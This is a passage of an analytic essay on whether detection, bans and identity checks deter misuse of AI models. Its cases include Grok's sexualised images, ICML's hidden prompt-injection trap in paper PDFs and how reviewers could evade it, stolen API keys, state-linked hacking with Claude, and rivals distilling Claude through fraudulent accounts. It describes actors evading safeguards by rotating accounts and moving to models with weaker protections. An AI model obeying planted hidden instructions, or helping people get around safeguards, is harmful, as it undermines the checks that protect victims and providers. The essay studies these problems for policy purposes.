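The second row comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, whose figure appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). She counted two days after the threat, so the threat did not stop the misuse. It is harder to tell whether the threat slowed the misuse, because the two counts probably covered different shares of Grok's output. Oh's figures imply fewer than 8,000 images of any kind an hour, while those of Conger and colleagues imply about 20,000. Her figure of 6,700 an hour is lower than the 8,300 or so implied by the estimate of 1.8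 million images in nine days, but this difference is weak evidence that the threat had an effect.

There are reasons to expect that Musk's threat had a weak effect. He threatened only people who made illegal content, and many users may have thought that a picture of an adult in a bikini was legal, as it was in some places. They also had reason to doubt that X would act. In an earlier audit, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them within three weeks but quickly removed similar images after copyright complaints. In Becker's terms, Musk described the penalty but gave no evidence that the chance of suffering it had changed.

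### What the paywall changed

The large fall came between the first and third rows, after X had restricted image generation to paying users. Two details count against traceability as the explanation, even though a subscriber has a payment card on file.

Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics. These subscribers were as easy to trace in December as in mid-January, and the paywall excluded everyone else. If the subscribers had carried on exactly as before and nobody new had signed up, the number of images would have fallen by 78% without anyone being deterred.

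The paywall could explain a fall in the *number* of images, but the *share* showing people in minimal attire also dropped, from about half to less than a tenth. That might be because subscribers had always asked for tamer pictures, but nobody seems to have checked. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users targeted, said that many of the accounts making images of her were already verified (Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

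Grok itself had also changed. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that in the days before the official block, researchers saw Grok turning down more requests from paying users, describing a scene instead of drawing it, or producing a toned-down version. Those refusals are a preventive control, and they overlap almost completely with the period in which traceability might have deterred users. They are a simpler explanation for the falling share.

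Payment may also identify people less well than X suggested. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted by Nolan, noted how easy it is to give false details and use a temporary payment method. Matthews (2026) reports that on 15 January people could still alter pictures on X without paying, by using an edit button instead of addressing Grok's account.

### Paying users who carried on

The best evidence about traceable users dates from after the block. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected a roughly random sample of about two million public conversations with Grok. They were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reader confirmed that in 1,526 someone had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the conversations analysed, or 2.94% without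 the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

By then X had officially limited image generation through Grok's account to subscribers, whose accounts should have had payment details attached. Even so, 839 users, 4.2% of everyone in the sample who asked for images, obtained such pictures in public. Of these users, 170 did it more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each in the sample alone.

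If X had suspended people after their first offence, few would have made repeat requests. Some repeat requesters may have made all their requests in one evening, before anyone could react, but repeat requesters accounted for a substantial share of cases throughout the five weeks. The findings suggest that being traceable does little to deter people when nobody traces them, but they don't show what prompt suspensions would have achieved.

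They are also weak evidence of how well the block worked. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before it, and warn that they cannot tell whether misuse was rising or falling. Their 3% also isn't comparable with the 53% in the table, because a picture of someone in minimal attire isn't necessarily of a real person or made against anyone's wishes. Still, the block let some misuse through, because many requests asked for small changes, such as a different outfit or a more transparent fabric, that a filter for nudity would miss.

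### Why the sequence is not an experiment

Other events make it hard to isolate the effect of traceability on Grok's users. To measure it directly, X would have needed to tell some subscribers, chosen at random, that it would pass their names to the police, while Grok kept answering everyone in the same way. Musk had advertised the feature in a post three days before he threatened its users, so demand was unusually high when researchers measured the threat's effect, and it might have fallen anyway. France opened an investigation on 2 January, followed by Britain's media regulator on 12 January and California on 14 January. Any of these could have frightened users or pushed xAI to tighten Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia also blocked Grok, which cut off users there regardless of how they saw the risk.

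Some of the misuse also moved out of public view, to Grok's own website and app, which the January restrictions did not cover. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations there and found that the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. Under X's new restrictions, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to sexualise people without their consent, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). A fall in public posts therefore overstates the fall in misuse, although a private image does less damage than one posted under the victim's own photograph.

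The Grok case supports blocking misuse more than threatening to punish it. It offers almost no evidence on whether traceability deters misuse, because X made its users somewhat traceable without visibly penalising them.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Academic peer review supplies the missing penalty. The reviewers have names, employers and reputations, and a conference can take away something they badly want.

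In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in AI, had two sets of rules for reviewers, one allowing limited help from a language model and the other forbidding it. The organisers did not assign the ban to anyone who had strongly preferred the other rules. They then added instructions, hidden from human readers, to the PDFs of the submitted papers, telling any language model to include certain unusual phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, those phrases would reveal that he had used one.

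In March the organisers announced that they had caught 506 reviewers this way, in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. These people were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, so the conference could reject their papers, and it rejected 497.

These reviewers had much to lose and only a few hours to gain, yet they broke a rule they had accepted, probably because they thought nobody could tell. The trap caught only careless reviewers, since anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer, or asked it about one paragraph at a time, would have escaped. So 1% is a minimum, and we don't know how many reviewers complied out of fear rather than principle. The rejections should make reviewers more aware of the risk next time. But reviewers who know about the trick can also search a file for hidden text, so a lower count in a later year could mean that more of them followed the rule or that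 more of them avoided detection.

In late 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned reviewers for its journals from using language models. AACR's own analysis with detection software found that AI-written text in reviews at first fell by half, then more than doubled in 2024, *Nature* reported in September 2025. AACR had announced the ban without a visible way of catching violators. The pattern resembles that of the British advertisements about booters, whose effect lasted little longer than the campaign. However, chatbots were improving and spreading at the time, so use might have risen even faster without the ban.

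The hospital trial differed from both cases because its email told each person that the hospital had seen what she did. ICML's reviewers learned they had been detected only when they lost their papers, and most of the publisher's reviewers never learned it.

### Planning violence in one's own account

Some people risk far more than a conference paper. The Florida financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend had a career at a well-known bank, and he used an account that led the FBI to him. He may not have known that anyone at OpenAI could read his messages, or he may have thought it very unlikely that anyone would. But he was also sending threats to the woman, who could have shown them to the police. It seems more likely that he was hardly thinking about consequences, in which case a clearer notice about monitoring would not have changed much.

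On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the fireworks and fuel in it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. The Las Vegas police said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to the sheriff, he had also kept a log that showed he believed the authorities were following him, though they weren't. He therefore overestimated his risk of detection but went ahead anyway.

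Becker's condition explains why being identifiable does little to deter someone who expects to be dead within the hour. He has no account, job or liberty left to lose, so the expected penalty is close to zero even if he is certain to be caught. The only exception is someone who cares what happens after his death, for example to his family or reputation.

A person who isn't deterred can still be stopped if someone notices early enough, can find him, and reaches him in time. Identity checks help even when they don't deter him, because police can use the real name and address on his account to find him. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company noticed the killer in time, but nobody went to stop her, and she carried out the attack, in which she also died.

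Livelsberger's questions were hard to identify as a threat. Exploding targets are sold legally to sport shooters, and many people want to know where to buy fireworks. Suppose that 20,000 people ask similar questions in a year and one of them is planning an attack. It would be absurd for police to visit them all, and a human reviewer would have no way to tell which one was the attacker. The Florida man, by contrast, stated his intention and gave a deadline. Detection can help stop people who write messages like his, but it will mostly miss those who ask only practical questions.

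### Lawful users who stay away

Monitoring can also discourage people who were never going to do any harm. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect in the traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. He compared views before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's revelations about internet surveillance by the US government. Views had been rising before June, but they then dropped at once by nearly 30% and kept declining.

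Reading an encyclopedia article about a terrorist group is legal, and some of the people who stopped were presumably students, journalists or voters following the news. The study has no randomized control group, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with events, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms for how much trouble each might cause, and found that users in 11 countries became less likely to search for terms they thought could get them into trouble with the US government.

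But when Sören Preibusch, then at Microsoft Research, examined how people used privacy tools and settings after the same revelations, he concluded that the effect was small and brief. Both findings can be true. Avoiding a search is easier than installing and using privacy software, so a mild worry could be enough to make people do the first but not the second.

Wikipedia readers turned away although nobody had threatened them, while Grok users ignored an explicit threat. What each group stood to gain explains some of the difference. Someone idly curious about a militant group gains so little from the article that even a slight, vague fear outweighs it, while someone who wants to humiliate a particular woman gains more, at least in his own eyes. Surveillance discourages the least committed people first, and on sensitive subjects most of these people are probably harmless.

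Detection can also deter people from asking legitimate questions, which a comparison with blocking can easily leave out. A security professional who is wrongly blocked can complain or appeal, so the provider hears about the mistake. But it has no record of a person who decides not to ask a chatbot about her husband's violence or the drugs her son takes. Penney has argued that people hold back like this less because they fear a legal penalty than because they want to conform when others may be watching. If he is right, a provider could not remove the effect just by promising to refer very few people to the police. It might do better to say precisely what its staff look for and what they never read.

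## Why does detection deter criminals less when they use false or stolen accounts?

The reviewers caught by ICML lost their papers because the conference knew who they were. A criminal caught using an account in a false name loses only that account, and one caught using someone else's account may lose nothing of their own.

### The cost of starting again

Someone who can replace a banned account will treat bans as a running cost. If a job brings in G, an account costs a, and he expects to lose n accounts along the way, the job pays as long as

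G > n × a

The fraudster who makes $2,000 with $20 accounts could lose 99 of them and still come out ahead. Professional criminals can afford to lose many more. One example is ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI links the group to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in payments, or very roughly $500,000 per breach. At $20 each, a member would have to lose about 25,000 accounts to wipe out the gain from an average breach.

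Replacing an account also takes time, but often not much. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic reports that the operator was back within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

### Using someone else's account

A criminal can avoid paying even the $20 by stealing a customer's API key, as the people Microsoft sued allegedly did. According to Anthropic, stolen access lets him sell that access, use computing that someone else pays for, and hide his identity, because the provider's records identify the key's owner.

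Stealing an API key shifts part of the penalty for misuse to the key's owner. If the provider blocks the key, the owner's software stops working. If the police ask whose key it was, they get the owner's name. The thief has to find another key, but he didn't pay for the one that was blocked.

Companies accidentally leave API keys for AI models in software they publish. Thieves collect these keys and sell them to brokers, who supply resellers. The resellers offer cheap access to the models and switch to another key when one runs out. Their customers include Chinese AI companies and people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Thieves also target individual users, and S-RM's *Claude AI targeted by session hijacking malware* (2026) reports one such attack.

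Banning a reseller's account may not stop the person who misused the model. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, any of whom could have gone to another reseller after a ban. Customers do run the risk that a reseller will cheat them. One group sold access to "Claude" that secretly ran on another model, and stole its customers' Anthropic login details to resell.

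The owner of a stolen key can help detect the theft because she knows which requests were hers. Her records can serve the same purpose as the hospital's list of who was treating a patient. If she notices an unexpected bill and cancels the key, the thief can no longer use it, even if nobody identifies him.

### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three operations that relied on stolen or resold access.

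| | ShinyHunters affiliates | Political hacker | Dating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A victim's key, for about three weeks | Stolen keys, for a month | Mostly accounts from resellers |
| When | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Spring 2026 | April 2026 |
| What Anthropic detected | Data theft, extortion and attacks on further victims | Attacks on 42 organisations, at least 14 of them successful | More than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people |
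| What followed | Bans, and warnings to authorities, companies and victims | Anthropic stopped the activity | Bans, and information for app stores and other AI companies |
| Who was responsible | Suspects known by aliases | One French speaker, not named | An app studio in China, no people named |

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from organisations they had broken into, and used one of them to break into a French retail chain and to continue attacking a non-profit. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so even a provider that noticed the stolen key after a day could have been too late for some victims.

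The political hacker attacked parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for running campaigns. The hacker then published a service that let anyone search by name for people connected with a particular political movement. Losing access to Claude could not undo this. The hacker had also used other people's keys throughout, so they had no account of their own to ban.

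The dating network ran more than 20 apps and claimed that all their members were human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. The studio paid real people to make video calls to reassure suspicious users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a reviewer who read only one would not have seen the fraud.

Unlike the hacker, the studio had to operate publicly, because its customers found the apps through Apple and Google and paid for messages inside them. Anthropic gave both companies the identities the studio used to publish its apps. Losing those listings could hurt the studio more than losing its Claude accounts, since it would have to attract new customers. But it had already disguised the links between its apps, presumably so that it could lose some and keep the others. Anthropic does not say whether the stores removed the apps, and it reports no arrests in any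 of the three cases.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Three cases are weak evidence of how criminals usually behave. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, rather than a random sample. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the 832 accounts as only a subset of the bans.

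Most of these users were preparing attacks. About 67% used Claude to write malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network they had already entered, and these had some of the highest risk scores.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up how threatening the user seems, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. An account can therefore score highly without a known victim. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw users asking for more help with work inside a victim's network.

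The rise could happen if bans worked well on less dangerous people, so it doesn't prove that bans fail to deter dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic banned 200 accounts in the first half of the year.

| | First half | Second half, if danger grows | Second half, if bans deter low-risk users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk or higher | 67 | 170 | 67 |
| Low risk | 133 | 133 | 52 |
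| Share at medium risk or higher | 33.5% | 56% | 56% |

The published shares are consistent with both the middle and last columns. The number of dangerous accounts has more than doubled in the middle column, while in the last column it hasn't changed and fear of a ban has driven away most low-risk users.

Like any count of bans, the sample also omits people who were deterred or went unnoticed. Because the study treats each account as a separate actor, someone who returned under a new name after a ban could be counted as two people whom Anthropic had caught, even though the first ban had failed to deter them.

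### Would identity checks help?

If new accounts are too easy to get, a provider can ask for proof of identity. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need a physical passport, driving licence or similar government document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or student cards. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its address and registration number.

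Anthropic can require an identity check, run by the company Persona, when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

For a criminal who won't use his own name, a check adds the price of another identity to each new account. The job stops paying when

price of an identity > G ÷ n − a

Take the misuser from earlier who sends 100 queries and loses about five accounts at $20 each.

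| | Small fraud | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Accounts lost | 5 | 5 |
| Identity price at which the job stops paying | $380 | $99,980 |

If a usable false identity cost $1,000, an identity check would deter small-time fraudsters but hardly affect extortionists. The check has a much larger effect on people who have only their own passport to show, because they would be risking prosecution instead of $20. Most casual misusers probably don't know how to get a false identity.

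Criminals can defeat identity checks with false documents or by getting a real person to pass the check for them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that did both on other companies' services. The group used automation to pass identity checks at marketplaces and financial exchanges, and kept the verified accounts for later. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks, then took over the newly verified accounts.

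A criminal with a stolen key avoids identity checks, because the owner has already passed them. Repeating the check can expose a thief in a chat account, since he can't take a selfie that matches the owner. It is less useful for an API key, which a company's software may use day and night with nobody present to respond. Stricter checks could make stolen keys more valuable by making it harder for criminals to open their own accounts.

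Identity checks also burden honest users. Some have no suitable document, and others don't want to share their passport and a photo of their face to use a chatbot. Persona stores the images, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that privacy advocates object to AI companies collecting identity data from millions of people, and that Anthropic has not said what share of users it will check.

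If a provider checked a million honest users and 1% could not pass, it would lock out 10,000 people. Checking only suspicious accounts would affect far fewer, but it would miss criminals whose accounts look normal. The trade-off is better for services that few people need and that criminals could use to do great damage, such as the powerful biology models for which Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed passport checks.

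### When the trail outlasts the account

A criminal who abandons an account can still leave evidence elsewhere, such as in payment records, because he eventually has to collect his money. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, while also extorting them. If that is true, whoever paid the rewards may have a record of where the money went.

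Criminals who use false accounts can also be identified through their own mistakes. A hacker who called himself Rey accidentally showed a password in a screenshot. According to ITPro's *15-year-old revealed as key player in Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters*, the journalist Brian Krebs connected the password to an email address, and other data then led to a family computer in Amman, Jordan. Krebs published the teenager's name in November 2025. Greig (2026), in *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*, reports that the authorities in Jordan detained the teenager only at the end of September 2026.

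When Krebs first identified him, Rey said he was already in contact with European police. If the allegations against him are true, he spent the next ten months committing serious crimes even though the police and the public knew his name.

On 15 September, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old in Amsterdam and later searched the storage devices they had seized, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). In October, the FBI arrested a cybersecurity executive from Toronto who specialised in negotiating with extortionists (*Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest*, Muncaster, 2026, gives the charges). By then, Rey was reportedly helping the FBI find other members. One arrest can therefore expose people who could not be identified from their own accounts. Anthropic had shared information about the group with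 the authorities, but there is no public evidence that this information led to any of these arrests.

The first arrest did not deter the remaining members. *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in the following days they stole sensitive data from the FBI and extorted a rival gang. Rey mocked both victims online with pictures of the arrested man's old avatar, which Krebs calls an apparent attempt to frame that man. Criminals can use a false identity to shift the blame to another criminal as easily as to the owner of a stolen key.

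The later arrests had more effect, and the website where the group published stolen data went offline. But on 23 November a new site appeared that the security company Cyble considers genuine (ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026)). The gap of roughly five weeks resembles the falls in attacks after police closed booters, though it may not reflect deterrence, since the people who ran the old site could have been in custody. ShinyHunters had also survived earlier arrests. Police arrested its original members in France one by one, while control of the name passed to others (Krebs's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026)).

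## Does detection deter state-backed groups and rival companies?

Police can put a member of ShinyHunters in prison if they find out who he is. A hacker who works for his own government can usually rely on it to protect him, and a company that copies a competitor's AI model can hide behind thousands of false accounts. Deterring either requires evidence of who was responsible and a penalty that matters to them.

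### Punishing the right attacker

Becker's condition deals with one offender and a fixed chance of punishment. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers, such as a government that several foreign states might hack. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which may look like normal activity or point to a particular attacker, for example because of the language in the code. She combines the signal with what she knows about each attacker's habits and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

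The model measures an attacker's gain on a scale where retaliation costs him 1. He attacks when

his gain > how much attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only to the extent that attacking makes retaliation more likely, because a defender who makes mistakes might retaliate against him even if he does nothing. The probability of retaliation can rise by at most 1, so an attacker who would gain more from attacking than he would lose from retaliation attacks even if he is sure that the defender will identify him.

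The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the right attacker, but hitting an innocent one costs her 1. She retaliates when

her confidence that he did it > 1 − y

If *y* is 0.25, she has to be more than 75% sure.

A defender can make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm occurs when the defender sees an attack that never happened. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test. A detection failure occurs when the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and bad engineering for the damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. Misidentification occurs when the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi because it thought Iraq had broken into military computers,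 but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

When a defender can mistake one attacker for another, each attacker's activity affects the risk the others face. If North Korea hacks more often, the defender becomes quicker to suspect North Korea and slower to suspect anyone else, so Russia can attack at less risk. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

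### When better detection weakens deterrence

In an example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks. Of those it notices, the Israeli attacks always look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi.

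| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Iran's confidence that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's confidence that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| When Iran retaliates | After every attack it notices | Never |
| Opportunities that Israel takes | 80% | 100% |
| Opportunities that Saudi Arabia takes | 50% | 100% |

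An attack that looks Saudi could now be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia then faces no retaliation and attacks at every opportunity, so more of the attacks that look Israeli are really Saudi. Iran's confidence that Israel is behind those attacks also falls below 75%, and it stops retaliating altogether.

More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover code that only North Korea uses. If an attack then comes from North Korean servers without that code, the investigators become less sure that North Korea was behind it, and the United States may not respond. In an example with a single attacker, this kind of improvement in evidence raises the chance of an attack from 25% to 33%.

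Other improvements always help the defender in the model, such as reducing false alarms or noticing more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart. She also does better if she commits in advance to how she will respond, much as a provider in the inspection game does better if it announces how often it reviews sessions. But she shouldn't commit to retaliating more after every signal, because retaliating less can be better when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

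These examples prove that better detection can weaken deterrence, but not that it often does. The effect also depends on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's detection is. An AI provider can ban an account without knowing who is behind it, so the problem mainly affects penalties that require identifying the attacker, such as criminal charges and sanctions. For instance, a provider might get better at noticing attacks through resold accounts without learning which of the reseller's customers was responsible. That would help it close accounts, but it could leave a government less certain about which country to blame.

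### Do indictments, sanctions and public naming work?

Since 2014, American prosecutors have publicly charged foreign hackers whom they had little hope of arresting. In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) count 24 cases, against 93 people in total, with a known or suspected link to a foreign state. Authorities had arrested only 6% of those people. Hinck and Maurer consider the effect on the states' behaviour unclear, and note that Russia had deflected charges against its spies.

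The most promising case is China. In 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, and the next year China agreed to stop such thefts. Reports suggest the thefts declined for a while, but it is hard to tell whether the charges were the reason, and the agreement had broken down by late 2018.

Charges might deter hackers even if they don't deter the government that employs them. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that charges may discourage individual hackers from working with particular states, although most charges don't lead to arrests. Charges can also disrupt operations even when they don't deter the hackers. Federal Times' *Is the US legal system an effective cyber deterrent* (2018) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who wrote that a group of Russian officers who had travelled abroad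 to hack difficult targets at close range could no longer do so once prosecutors had charged them. Hinck and Maurer add that an indictment lets the police seize websites and shows defenders which tools to look for.

Governments also use sanctions, which freeze a person's assets and may include a travel ban. In September 2025, RUSI, a British defence think tank, brought together officials and researchers to discuss whether sanctions work against state hackers. The participants reported that the effects varied by country.

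| Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Russian intelligence officers | Limited, and some have won praise at home |
| Iranian hackers | Less access to Western technology and financial services |
| North Korean hackers | They still steal cryptocurrency, but find it much harder to turn into usable money |
| Chinese hackers | Limited effect on individuals, but the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the 2015 talks |

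Several participants had worked on sanctions policy, so they may have been inclined to think sanctions useful. They also had little data, especially from the European Union, which had sanctioned only 17 people and four organisations under its cyber rules since 2019. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, find it unclear whether attempts at deterrence have meaningfully reduced attacks. Researchers could count booter attacks with decoys, but nobody has a similar count of espionage, because the victims of successful spying don't know it happened.

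According to RUSI, the companies that serve hackers, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, are more vulnerable to sanctions than intelligence officers are. An exchange needs banks and customers, while an officer may own nothing abroad and have no plans to travel. By this reasoning, a rival AI company with international business should be easier to deter than an intelligence officer.

### State-linked hackers who used Claude

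In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the Claude Code attacks disguised as defensive work to a group it believed had Chinese state backing. The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims.

The method remained in use after the accounts were closed. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and freely available software could reproduce much of it. Anthropic's report that month describes two more espionage operations.

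| | Russian-linked group | Changsha group |
|---|---|---|
| Who | At least one Russian speaker, in a group that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard | Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates |
| Targets | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone companies | About 50 organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies |
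| What they obtained | Email from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records | Students' personal data, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizens' names and addresses |
| What Anthropic did | Disrupted the activity and shared intelligence | Banned the accounts and added monitoring |

Western governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's members have little reason to fear a ban. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, they probably gain far more from an attack than they would lose from any retaliation by an AI company, so they would attack even if Anthropic could identify them every time. Detection can still interrupt them, but it didn't recover the stolen email, and Anthropic does not say whether the group returned or moved to another model.

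The group had also used AI agents to modify its malicious programs whenever a security product detected them, until they went undetected again. Detection by security companies used to force spies to spend weeks building new tools, but rebuilding may now take much less time. A provider that cuts off such a group takes away the system that does the rebuilding, which could slow the group down more than losing an ordinary account slows down a fraudster. The effect depends on how good a model the group can switch to.

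The two Changsha students are harder to classify because their operation collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic names no agency that directed it. One of the students was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. American charges could stop someone like him from studying or working abroad, which fits the Carnegie Endowment's argument about individuals. But charges might matter less to him if the company values the skills that led to them.

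A ban can also come after the AI has finished its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who, according to Anthropic, was working with the state intelligence service. He used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned his account. The same report covers state-linked biological research, where acting late could do much more harm.

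### How rivals copied Claude

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to companies that copy Claude covertly and without permission, and it doesn't offer Claude in China.

Copying a model saves a rival much of the time and computing power it would need to develop the same abilities. Anthropic also sees a danger to the public. In its research, a model that learned from a more capable one could gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when few of the copied answers dealt with those subjects. The safeguards that stop people from misusing Claude don't carry over to the copy.

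Anthropic first publicly accused Chinese companies in February 2026. According to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic named seven companies, including the same three.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
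|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | – | No figure |

If these figures are right, public naming did not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek. Moonshot's total for three months is larger than the February total for all three companies combined. Naming may still have had some effect, since the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at recognising copying.

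The companies collected Claude's answers in different ways. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar, while Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations to Claude. SenseTime bought some of its material from data vendors, who had got it from services that resell or relay access to Claude.

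### Alibaba changed accounts and Zhipu changed models

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen model.

After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. If each account cost $20, like the fraudster's, replacing 5,000 would cost $100,000, which is very little for a company that wants to improve a leading AI model. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Sharing accounts makes it harder to tell which company is responsible for what, as in the example with Israel and Saudi Arabia.

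The campaign also continued after Anthropic had complained to the US government. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter to senators, dated 10 June, in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, through almost 25,000 accounts. If that count is comparable with the September one, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. It may not be, because Anthropic could later have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the campaign also came after a White House warning.

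By contrast, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, responded to strict safeguards by switching models. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it set out to copy the hacking skills of leading American models, starting with Claude Fable. Fable's strict cybersecurity safeguards made its answers less useful, and Zhipu's employees eventually gave up on it and moved to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

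Blocking has an advantage over banning when a company doesn't fear punishment. A ban makes copying slightly more expensive but doesn't reduce the value of the answers. Blocking does, so it affects even a company that can replace its accounts indefinitely.

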